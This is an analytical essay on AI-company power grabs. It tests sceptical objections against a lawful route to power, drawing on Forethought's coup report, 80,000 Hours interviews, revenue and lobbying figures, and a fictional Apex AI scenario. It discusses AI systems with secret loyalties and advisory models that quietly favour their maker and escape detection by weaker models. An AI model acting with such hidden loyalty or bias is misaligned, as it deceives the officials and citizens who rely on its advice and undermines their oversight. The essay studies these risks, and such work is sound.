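# Sceptical arguments about AI company power grabs, tested against slow and lawful accumulation of power

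## What the sceptics argue, and what a lawful route to power would be

An insider power grab is an attempt by people who run or work at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general AI models) to gain control over a state or society. The worry rests on an old observation that even dictators need other people to collect taxes and hold the guns, and those people can refuse. If AI systems did that work for whoever controlled them, a very small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

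In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three risk factors. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt such a coup. The first risk factor is an AI workforce, especially military robots, that openly obeys an institution's leader even when the orders are illegal. The second is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group. A chief executive who had replaced employees with obedient AI systems could order them to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and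 hacking that nobody else can match. These scenarios assume AI far more capable than what existed when the report came out in April 2025, but they do not assume that only one company has it.

A coup, in the narrow sense, is a sudden and illegal seizure of state power. Davidson uses the word more loosely. His "executive coups" include Venezuela, where an elected leader removed the checks on his office over many years, partly by changing the law. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing company insiders, because it distinguishes a sudden, illegal plot from a slow, lawful accumulation of power. But as Venezuela shows, presidents have already taken slow, formally legal routes to domination, even if companies have not.

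### Five reasons to doubt it

Many people find the idea of an AI company seizing power far-fetched, but there seems to be no standard statement of their case and no school of sceptics. The objections come mostly from people who take the danger seriously and want it addressed. Rob Wiblin put some of them to Davidson in an April 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Zershaaneh Qureshi pressed Hadshar harder in a later interview for 80,000 Hours, and Daniel Filan questioned Davidson on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The sceptics have some support from history, since Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely saw even an attempt.

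The most familiar objection is that a conspiracy would leak. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of people have a part in developing a model such as GPT-5, and any of them might notice tampering and report it. The coup report supports the objection in the case of private armies, since raising one without advanced AI takes so many people and so much time that the authorities would shut it down while it was still weak. Even a plot involving few people could leave evidence. Davidson said on AXRP that a company that trained a secret loyalty into a model would have to worry for years about being exposed by its training records, by employees with better analysis tools, or by someone running a new test on an old copy of the model. The objection therefore assumes that a power grab needs many participants or leaves lasting traces, and concludes that someone will find out and talk before the plot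 becomes dangerous.

Another sceptical argument is that nobody can seize a state without committing serious crimes, so an executive who weighs the odds will not try, and one who tries will fail and go to prison. The interviewers spell this out the least of the five arguments, perhaps because it seems too obvious. Qureshi appeals in general terms to institutions that exist to preserve democracy, and Hadshar agrees that the law is one of the things now holding power-seekers back. Besides the threat of prosecution, a plotter faces the risk that the people whose help he needs may refuse unlawful orders. Davidson describes American military personnel as loyal to the Constitution, strongly opposed to breaking the law, and confident that their colleagues feel the same. When Filan asked whether any arms manufacturer had ever used its own fighter planes to take over, Davidson knew of no case, and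 he gave soldiers' commitment to the rule of law as one reason. The nearest corporate precedent he could offer was the "banana republic", in which a rich American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country.

Davidson's other reason for the good behaviour of arms makers was that a country buys from several of them, and they would all have to collude. Sceptics similarly argue that rival AI companies would stop any one company from seizing power. Filan said one can ask of any frightening use of AI why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop it. The argument assumes that several companies have systems of similar strength and that each would lose badly if another came out on top, so they would act against the leader in whatever ways they could, from outselling it to exposing it. Davidson conceded that if a competitor's systems ran half the military, it would be much less clear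 that a coup could work. Hadshar's problem profile for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, allows that automated AI research may speed itself up only weakly, in which case no developer would get and keep a big lead.

Qureshi's strongest arguments are about the state. She pointed out that even the richest people in the world today cannot simply decide major policies. Politicians need votes, and voters already distrust AI companies. Existing elites have money, connections and strong reasons to resist newcomers. Military procurement is slow, and established suppliers do not want to lose their place. Davidson adds that armed forces take security seriously, watch for foreign spies, and would probably have people or other AI systems review any design a company handed them. These arguments rest on the premise that governments command force and money that no company has, and that officials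 want to keep it that way. Governments can also regulate a company or break it up. Hadshar's profile concedes that this default response might be enough, but only if the people with power today can tell what is going on.

The fifth argument is that the attempt would ruin the company. A frontier company depends on the goodwill of customers, staff and investors. The check is that they would leave once they learned of the attempt, so reaching for power would destroy the business that made it possible. Nobody in these exchanges states the whole argument, but its parts are there. Filan observed that the heads of AI labs appear to have rather comfortable lives, and doubted that they would risk them. He was discussing a one-in-twenty chance that the AI would turn out to have its own agenda and take over, but the same reasoning applies to commercial ruin. Davidson said that if outsiders found a secret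 loyalty, "the game's up". Qureshi thinks the average ChatGPT user already expects it to be less than impartial about OpenAI, its maker, so there is little trust to lose.

All five draw on what Qureshi called her main remaining doubt, that almost nobody on the planet wants extreme concentration of power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar gave two main reasons why the vast majority might still not prevail: events might move too fast for institutions to respond, and people might lose the ability to understand what was happening. The coup report gives similar replies. If a company had no human engineers, nobody would be there to blow the whistle, and a company with a big enough lead would have no serious rivals. These are serious replies, but they depend on the forecasts behind them, and a reader who expects slower progress can reject most of them.

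Another reply relies much less on forecasts. The five arguments all assume a secret plot, but companies can also act openly. Davidson himself noticed how much depends on secrecy. He told Filan that a company planting secret loyalties has to fear discovery, whereas a president who centralises power does everything in plain sight, claims a legitimate reason at every step, and so cannot get caught.

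### Lawful accumulation

In lawful accumulation, a company or its leaders gain power over years through acts that are each legal when done and that need no secret plan. They do this through sales, government contracts, lobbying and public favour. Forethought touches on it when discussing how AI models might learn to refuse to help with a coup. It says there is no sharp line between some of the relevant misuse and legal activity such as lobbying, and that a model may not be able to recognise the misuse within a single session.

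Legality, speed and intention are separate but easily confused. A company might become powerful very fast without breaking any law, for instance by being the first to automate its own research. Bribery is illegal but can go on for decades. Executive coups are slow and entirely deliberate. Hadshar imagines a fast change that nobody intended, in which a race to the bottom exposes the public to highly persuasive AI systems that soon leave everyone slightly mad.

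Hadshar has sorted these dangers with a two-by-two grid. One axis separates outcomes where humans hold the concentrated power from those where AI systems do. The other runs from deliberate power-seeking to emergence, where power concentrates through forces that nobody controls. She treats both axes as matters of degree and expects most real cases to combine deliberate power-seeking with emergence. She thinks this distinction matters more than whether power concentrates suddenly or gradually, and she sees no obvious reason to think emergent concentration is less bad. She is not especially attached to the grid, which groups together things she would prefer to separate, and she told Qureshi that researchers should consider both strategic actors and structural forces.

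That seems right, but the grid leaves out legality, which matters for judging the sceptics because their argument from punishment depends almost entirely on it. The argument from leaks depends more on intention, since an informant needs a hidden purpose to reveal. Speed affects the state's response, because there may be no obvious day to act against a gradual rise. Slow, lawful accumulation specifies speed and legality but leaves intention open. One executive may want to run the country, while another may want only next year's contracts. If neither needs a secret plan, both can follow the same route, although only the first is attempting a power grab.

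One test of whether accumulated power deserves comparison with a coup is the definition in Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. The paper starts from Max Weber and takes power to be the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Concentration becomes extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and when the resulting order sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment must all be present, so a company that merely gets very rich does not qualify.

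None of those elements requires a crime. Stead and Hobbs's routes to acquisition include a lab that gradually builds a lead, and a developer that makes its systems available to everyone while keeping almost all the economic benefit. Disempowerment can come through corporate capture of governing bodies or control of infrastructure that governments cannot do without. Entrenchment can come from dependence alone, once the alternatives have disappeared.

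Hadshar sets a similar threshold, at which a very small group makes nearly all the decisions that matter. The world is far from that point, and according to her profile, no company currently earns as much as 1% of world output. But she thinks the outward forms of democracy could remain. In the future she described to Qureshi, elections continue. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the big technology companies, the candidates compete over handouts, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment out of public view.

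### Cases on the edge

Some acts are legal only because the law never anticipated them or because somebody changed it first. Davidson and Filan give the example of an automated army. Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current American law to program military robots to follow only the president's instructions, because the drafters of the Constitution never imagined such a thing. This would go against the spirit of the Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it. A company could also seek a new rule that helps it. What it does under an exemption belongs to the lawful route if it won the exemption through open lobbying, but not if it paid bribes. Changing the law is public, however, and may provoke voters or competitors even where it removes the grounds for prosecution.

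Gaps in the rules may matter as much as changes to them. Forethought gives the insertion of secret loyalties into AI systems as an example of something that could enable a coup but is not technically illegal. A secret loyalty still falls outside lawful accumulation, because it needs concealment. *Extreme power concentration* points out that AI advisers might favour the company that built them, either because someone trained them to or because nobody thought carefully about how their training would skew them. The second case is harder to classify, because nothing is concealed unless somebody at the company notices the bias and decides to say nothing.

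Civil breaches that end in a payment are also hard to classify. If a company uses material it has no right to, or breaks a contract, and later settles, the act was not legal when done, so strictly it falls outside the definition. But a company with enough revenue can treat the settlement as a cost and carry on with the same leadership and market share, so for most purposes such a breach belongs with the lawful route. An order to divest a business or stop selling a product is different because it takes away power as well as money.

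Some conduct, such as very heavy spending on elections, is lawful but widely thought illegitimate. It still falls within the definition. Courts have no violation to rule on in such cases, but disgust can still lead voters, journalists and employees to act.

### The test

A check on power needs a trigger, an identifiable event such as a crime or an exposed plot. The sceptical arguments depend on quite different triggers.

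| Argument | What sets the check off | What the lawful route would have to contain |
|---|---|---|
| It would leak | An insider recognises wrongdoing and tells someone | Something hidden that is worth telling |
| The law would punish it | A prosecutor, regulator or plaintiff can point to a breach | A breach whose remedy costs power as well as money |
| Rivals would block it | A competitor sees a threat to itself and can answer it | A gain that other companies cannot share or copy |
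| The state would step in | Officials fear for their own authority, or voters demand action | A moment when acting looks cheaper to officials than waiting |
| It would ruin the company | Customers, staff or investors learn something they will not forgive | Conduct that repels the people the company depends on |

If the lawful route supplies the trigger often enough and early enough to matter, the argument holds and the risk is still lower. If the trigger never comes, or comes after the company has become too strong, the argument fails. Less obviously, the argument may reverse, so that the thing the sceptic relied on helps the company. Filan's remark about the president's robots shows how the law could help a power grab it was expected to prevent. If the robots' obedience is arguably legal, he said, then at some point "you'd be doing the coup if you resisted".

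The main difficulty for people who stand to lose power will often be recognising the threat. Hadshar doubts that business elites could easily tell the usual amount of collusion among their peers from a development that will permanently take away their power. She accepts that they would "fight tooth and nail" if they could tell the difference and had no more urgent worries.

The verdict can also depend on whether the danger is one company or the whole industry. Qureshi suggested, and Hadshar agreed, that even if several AI companies were closely matched, power could become intolerably concentrated in their top executives as a group. Stead and Hobbs's definition also covers this case, since it includes a small group of actors as well as a single one. Competition might keep any one chief executive from taking over, as it does in a scenario from the AI Futures Project, without stopping the companies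 from gaining at everyone else's expense.

Nobody gains power merely because a check is never triggered. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stayed permanently at its present level, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. Qureshi's remark that the very rich cannot simply dictate policy would also apply to a company that broke no law and alarmed nobody, unless its contracts, customers and friends in government together gave it power that money alone does not buy.

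## How an AI company could gain power step by step within the law

The lawful route has roughly six steps. A company earns revenue and raises capital. Its customers, including government agencies, come to depend on its systems. Taxes on AI become a growing share of government revenue. The company gains influence over the rules, and its systems advise the officials and voters who might object. Finally, AI replaces the employees, civil servants and soldiers who could have refused to cooperate. The order is loose, because a company may lobby long before it pays much tax, and a favourable rule brings in more revenue. Nobody needs to plan the later steps while taking the earlier ones. But a company can get stuck at any step, and if that happens early, it remains an ordinary large company.

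### Revenue and capital

The route starts with a model that people will pay for. Selling access to it brings in revenue, and the prospect of more revenue lets the company raise capital by selling shares. These are ordinary business steps on an unusual scale. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported $81 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) and $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. Anthropic then raised $81 billion in the biggest public offering ever, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report.

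Hadshar expects AI to let money buy much more influence than it does now. She told 80,000 Hours that a billionaire who wants a lot of work done today has to find skilled people willing to do it, and that beyond a certain size an organisation gains little from hiring more. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computing power allows, so it can turn money into labour almost directly. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI could do work on that scale, a rich company would have to persuade far fewer people that its plans were acceptable.

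However, the company that trains an AI may not keep the money it brings in, so AI could make others very rich without making that company powerful. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within twelve months, nearly as much as a year's revenue at the October rate, and some contracts require it to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less. Much of what its customers pay therefore goes to cloud companies and chip makers. If competing AI companies cut their prices, customers keep the gains instead.

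A company's wealth also doesn't all belong to its founders. Their stake shrinks each time the company sells new shares. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and at that price an $81 billion offering would give new owners about 6% of the company. Founders can keep control with a small stake if their shares carry extra votes, but their power then depends on the corporate charter and the courts that uphold it.

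### How large the companies would have to grow

One way to judge how far AI companies are from outweighing governments is to compare their revenue with world output, which 80,000 Hours puts at $110 trillion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. One per cent of world output is $1.1 trillion, or 22 times as much. OpenAI's revenue would have to double about four and a half times to reach that level (the base-2 logarithm of 22 is about 4.5).

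| | Annualised revenue | Compared with world output | Doublings to 1% | Doublings to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 0.05% | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | 0.07% | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Both together | $131 billion | 0.12% | 3.1 | 6.4 |

At one doubling a year, either company would pass 1% in 2030 or 2031 and 10% around 2034. Growth in the rest of the world economy might delay the 10% date by half a year. The starting figures are shaky, since Anthropic's comes from internal data that no outsider has verified and OpenAI's comes from unnamed sources. But errors of this kind don't change the dates much. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI was nearing $70 billion, well above the figure reported later, but the gap is only half a doubling, or about half a year of growth at this rate.

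More seriously, revenue exaggerates how large these companies are. World output counts only value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms, so that a chip or unit of electricity does not count twice. Anthropic earned $1.70 in the third quarter for every dollar it spent on computing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, so computing took about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue. Even if all the rest went on wages and profit, Anthropic's value added would be about $33 billion a year, or 0.03% of world output, which adds 1.3 doublings to each journey.

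The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable either. Anthropic includes everything it sells through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The report also puts OpenAI's operating loss at $10.9 billion on quarterly revenue of $10 billion. OpenAI's value added was therefore negative unless about half of its costs were for its own staff and equipment.

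Walmart has the highest revenue of any company, at $680 billion a year, or about 0.6% of world output by the same flawed comparison. Anthropic would overtake it if its revenue doubled slightly more than three times. Walmart has plenty of lobbyists, but few people worry that it will take over the United States, so size alone cannot make an AI company dangerous.

Assuming that revenue doubles every year may understate growth in the near future and greatly overstate it after that. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before, but even the slower pace would more than quadruple revenue in a year. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). PYMNTS mentions a revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, about a quarter less than yearly doubling from the October level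 would produce. OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly moved in October and November.

Demand would limit a company's growth at a later stage. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour. A company with sales equal to ten per cent of world output would take in $11 trillion a year, more than a fifth of that amount. Sales that high are hard to imagine while AI does only part of most jobs. Even an AI system that could do every job in full would sell for less than $50 trillion a year if several companies offered one, because competition would lower the price.

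### Outgrowing the world

Some people ask whether growth could make one actor richer than the rest of the world combined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a toy model of how a small lead might lead to this. If two economies follow the same growth path and one is a year ahead, the ratio between their outputs stays constant when the growth rate is constant, but rises when growth keeps accelerating. In the paper's example, the follower's output at time *t* is *e* to the power *t*², and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's output is then *e* to the power (2*t* + 1) times the follower's, which is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2.

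The model leaves out trade, copying and politics. 80,000 Hours thinks the outcome is possible, but only under demanding conditions. The actor would have to start with more than half of world output, stop its technology from spreading, and accept both the losses from trading less and the risk that factions inside it might later follow its example. A company with a tenth of world output would have to grow ninefold relative to everyone else to reach half. It could hardly do so by selling AI, because its customers would run out of money, so it would need its own mines, factories and power stations.

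This is the most speculative part of the case, and a company could gain a great deal of power without it. No country earns more than a quarter of world output, so a company that earned 1% of it would be equal in size to at least 4% of any national economy. If a country's government also relied on the company's products, the company might have much more influence than Walmart.

### Customers who cannot easily leave

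A company gains power over its customers when leaving becomes expensive. This can happen lawfully when a customer signs a supply contract, perhaps with a discount for a long commitment, and then spends years building its work around the product. Anthropic's filing lists more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, and about 250 that brought in at least $10 million. These figures don't show how dependent the customers are, since a bank that spends $10 million with one supplier may be testing another.

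*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how dependence could deepen without any pressure from the supplier. Firms adopt AI because their competitors do. Once they expect AI to take over a task, they stop training people for it, sometimes well before the AI is good enough. After some years, a firm or a ministry may have nobody left who could do the work without AI.

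That makes the customer dependent on AI, but not necessarily on any one company's AI. If a competitor's model is nearly as good and switching is easy, the supplier has little power over anyone. OpenAI's sales stalled after a disappointing model release, which suggests that customers still base their spending on the latest product. This step therefore depends heavily on how often a different company takes the technical lead. Government agencies, with their security rules and slow procurement, may find it harder to switch than private firms, and it is unclear how much a state would lose by breaking with a supplier.

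### Why states need their citizens

As AI does more of the work, income moves from wages to the owners of AI systems and of the firms that use them, and the tax base moves with it. The company only has to trade and pay what it owes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this shift could change whom governments serve.

Elections are the visible reason a democratic state pays attention to its citizens. Another reason, perhaps a more important one, is that states cannot function without them, according to the paper. States need people to work in the economy and the administration, pay taxes, and serve in the army and the police. Competing with its neighbours for prosperity gives a government a reason to build schools, and needing motivated soldiers gives it a reason to extend political rights. Nobody has ever seen a modern state without this dependence, so its importance is easy to underrate.

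Oil-rich states partly show what might happen when a government depends less on its citizens' work. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a government that lives largely on income that doesn't come from its people's work, such as oil revenue. It taxes its citizens little, they take less part in politics, and it can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state living on AI profits would behave similarly. It would lose less by neglecting its people's education or rolling back their civil liberties, and it would not need to abolish elections to do so. 80,000 Hours goes further and suggests that such a government might mostly cater to the interests of huge AI companies.

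The oil comparison does not really support that last point. In many oil states the government owns the oil, and the money frees rulers from depending on their citizens without making them depend on an oil company. A government that could tax a few rich AI companies at will might likewise be independent of both voters and companies. To gain from this step, a company needs something to withhold. It could legally move its operations abroad, postpone a data centre, or point out to the treasury how much revenue a new rule would lose. These moves carry more weight if one company pays a large part of the tax, and less if many companies share it or if the profits, and the tax bills, end up with chip makers and customers.

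The shift may also be slow or incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century despite much automation. A company that runs at a loss, as OpenAI does, pays little or no tax on profits. In a survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it did not give a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automated until 2116.

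Slow change would not necessarily give much warning. In a simplified projection in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise through the early part of automation and collapse only later, before the last tasks are automated. Income tax revenue would therefore stay strong for years. Redistribution could then protect people's living standards, but the paper argues that it would not restore their bargaining power, because the state would no longer depend on the citizens it supports.

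### Rules and advice

A company that pays a lot of tax and supplies several ministries has good access to the people who write the rules. It can lobby them, give expert testimony and donate to campaigns to try to win an exemption, a technical standard that suits its products or approval for a merger. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a company with a temporary lead might make it permanent. It could buy exclusive rights to scarce minerals or good sites for power stations before others saw their value, file patents on an unprecedented scale, and influence regulation while it still had the lead.

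An AI company could gain power lawfully without a grand plan. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation, because it would reduce their future profits. They also mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. But tobacco companies eventually lost many of those fights, other industries have lobbyists too, and how reliably money buys political results is disputed.

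AI advice could influence the same officials more quietly. A company can legally sell an assistant or give it away, and update it from time to time. If enough people trust the assistant, the company gains some say over which options they consider. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, though humans would still sign everything. The company might openly instruct its model to present the case for light regulation, or the model might pick up an unintended slant from its training data. Neither requires secrecy, unlike a deliberately hidden bias.

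Users can guard against a biased model by also asking another company's model, and researchers can test models for bias. These checks work best against a bias that benefits one AI company at the expense of another. They work less well where all AI companies want the same thing, such as a low tax on automated work, because their models might share the same bias. A biased model would also have limited influence if people turn out to be hard to persuade.

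### Staff who could refuse

The last step consists of ordinary staffing decisions, such as redundancies, a hiring freeze, or a ministry's purchase of software instead of another year's recruits. These decisions leave fewer people in the organisation who can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use their own judgement when they apply a law to the public. Governments may prefer AI to such officials because a well-controlled system does not take bribes, build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience. Employers have a simpler motive, because a human worker comes with a minimum wage, safety rules and social security contributions, and an AI system has few equivalent costs.

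Inside the AI company, these decisions shift power from the workforce to the executives. Hadshar imagines waves of layoffs after which a small group at the top commands loyal AI systems. Inside the state, the government normally gains power because it, rather than the supplier, gives the systems their orders. The company gains only if it keeps some control after the sale, through updates, maintenance or terms of use that let it withdraw the service.

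Partial automation could even give the remaining workers more power. If AI does nine-tenths of a department's work and the rest still needs people, those few workers can stop all of it by refusing to do their part. A government can also require by law that a person sign certain decisions. Workers' ability to refuse stops being a check only when AI can do nearly all of the work and nobody has required that people keep a role in it.

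### The Apex AI scenario

80,000 Hours combines most of these steps in a fictional story that it describes as very stylised. In 2029 an American firm called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists, and its models begin to improve very quickly. Competitors, some of them in China, are only months behind. Afraid of losing to China, the US government merges all American AI development into Project Fortress, under a classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

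By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and decides on military AI procurement and the redistribution of income. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another company, Paradox AI, which would give one company control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would lead to collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, usually weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models, get persuasive arguments that the merger is good for the country.

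By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other economies have stagnated. Systems under the executives' control draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what its other members see. The executives therefore don't need to seize the council outright, though they could.

| Apex's move | What carries it | Does it need hidden bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating its research and pulling ahead | Research and investment | No |
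| Three of the nine council seats | Government appointment | No |
| Supplying the council's systems | Government contracts | No |
| Becoming a main source of tax revenue | Ordinary trade | No |
| Getting the merger past the president | A decision not to block it | Perhaps not, if fear of China is strong enough |
| Steering the council and the public's information | AI systems that favour Apex undetected | Yes |

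Apex gets its position in 2032 almost entirely by lawful means. The biggest favour comes from the government, which gives up competition at home to beat a rival abroad. Conflict-of-interest rules would normally keep executives out of decisions about their own merger, so somebody would have to exempt them. The secrecy is also lawful, because the government has classified the council's work.

Up to that point, though, Apex has three votes out of nine. Its strong influence becomes control because the council's AI systems quietly further its interests and no weaker model can detect it. The story does not make clear whether anybody built this bias in. If somebody did, Apex has left the lawful route and is relying on something close to a secret loyalty. If the bias arose during training and nobody noticed, the route remains lawful, but the executives are benefiting by luck from a bias they do not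 control, and it is harder to see why every major decision would match their wishes. If the AI systems were honest, Apex would be an extremely powerful contractor, but the six other council members could still find out what it was doing and vote against it.

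## How far money and persuasion turn into political influence

Unlike the fictional Apex, a real company starts with no votes on a government council. Its revenue and millions of users give it political power only if they change what officials decide. Political scientists have tried for decades to measure how often money does this, mostly in the United States, and they disagree. None of them has studied a company as rich as an AI company might be in the 2030s.

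### What donations buy

In the 1970s, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies donate so little to politics if donations can buy government decisions worth enormous sums to them. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, answered that donations mostly don't buy policy. Most campaign money came from individuals, who gave more as they got richer, much as they might spend more on any other interest. Contributions had not grown relative to the economy in a hundred years.

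Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and found that only one in four studies supported the popular idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. The effect of contributions is hard to measure because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. A senator from an oil state may take oil money and vote for drilling, but she would probably vote for it anyway because her constituents work in the industry. Once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between legislators and between constituencies, they found little remaining relationship between money and votes.

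This is good evidence that donations of the size then common did not buy votes, but weaker evidence about a very rich AI company. The paper came out before the court decisions of 2010, which treated independent political spending as protected speech and let outside groups spend without limit, so its data include nobody who put $100 million behind a single cause. It also relies on recorded votes, so it would miss a donor who persuaded a committee chair to drop a bill before it reached a vote.

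Access is easier to study because researchers can run an experiment. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports one run with a political organisation, which asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the attendees had donated to campaigns, but the organisation told only a randomly chosen group of offices this. Those offices made senior policymakers available three to four times as often as the others.

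Such meetings were still rare. According to a news report on Election Law Blog, 2.4% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff when they did not know about the donations. That is fewer than five offices, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The reason for the preference is also uncertain. ThinkProgress quoted the two researchers as saying that offices might want the donors' money, or might expect donors to be better informed and more likely to vote.

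In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, the researchers inferred that big donors would get access much more easily, since the donors in the experiment were neither rich nor well known. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The head of a company that supplies the Pentagon, or that plans a data centre in the member's district, would probably get a meeting without donating, so a donation may add little access. A politician who grants a meeting also has not yet agreed to anything.

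### Who gets their way

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined whose wishes government policy follows, using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each question, they estimated support for the change among people on middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile, recorded which major interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether it happened. The preferences of the well-off and of the interest groups predicted the outcome. After accounting for both, they found that the preferences of people on middle incomes had almost no effect.

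Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to separate their influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found only 185 questions on which the majorities of the two groups disagreed, and the rich got their way on 53% of them. Omar Bashir argued that the original statistical test would tend to miss the middle group's influence even if it existed.

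A less disputed finding, and perhaps a more useful one here, is that everybody often failed to get the changes they wanted. When four out of five well-off people supported a change, the government adopted it only about 45% of the time. When one in five did, the government adopted it about 18% of the time. Opposition from the well-off was therefore a fairly reliable sign that a proposal would fail, but their support did not guarantee success.

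None of this measures what a single huge company could obtain. The 90th percentile is mostly people like dentists and middle managers. An AI company has far more to spend than they do, but it also wants more specific things, which other people are more likely to notice and object to.

The study closest to the question of company size is *Political Power and Market Power*, in which Cowgill, Prat and Valletti combined American data on mergers from 1999 to 2017 with records of lobbying and campaign contributions. After mergers, companies tended to lobby more and were more likely to set up their own lobbying teams. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker. The increase in lobbying makes sense if competitors normally share the benefit of a favourable rule, since a company that has bought its competitors keeps more of that benefit and has more reason to lobby for the rule.

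An AI company that absorbed its rivals would therefore probably spend more on politics. But the study shows only an association, and a company's plans for growth might explain both its mergers and its lobbying. The study also measures what companies spent on influence, which may differ greatly from how much influence they got.

### The AI companies in Washington

By Tullock's standard, AI companies still spend very little. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, a record for each, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the third quarter, they spent $2.11 million and $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company, according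 to Ashley Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Semafor, 2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would spend about $8.4 million a year, or roughly $1 for every $10,000 of its annualised revenue.

Some published totals are larger because they count different things. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, puts combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at $7.5 million in the third quarter and about $37 million since the start of 2024. The companies' own figures for that quarter add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a different legal definition of lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts all payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work in 2025 at almost $130 million, with Microsoft, Meta and Google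 spending the most.

Even modest sums pay for a large lobbying presence. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), more than one for every two members of Congress. According to lobbying filings, Anthropic lobbied on a child-safety bill, export controls and who should pay for the electricity that data centres use. OpenAI's subjects included security testing of its most advanced models and antitrust protection for competitors that share information.

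It is hard to tell from such a list whether a company raised a subject itself or was responding to somebody else. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills, and POGO cites a count that classes about half as attempts to reduce harm. The companies disagree with one another, and some favour more oversight.

AI companies ran a large campaign to persuade Congress to stop the states from regulating AI, but Congress refused, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting.

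### The 2026 elections

The industry spent far more on elections, mainly through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It was modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies had used to punish hostile candidates and help friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future supports replacing state AI laws with light federal rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts its funding at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

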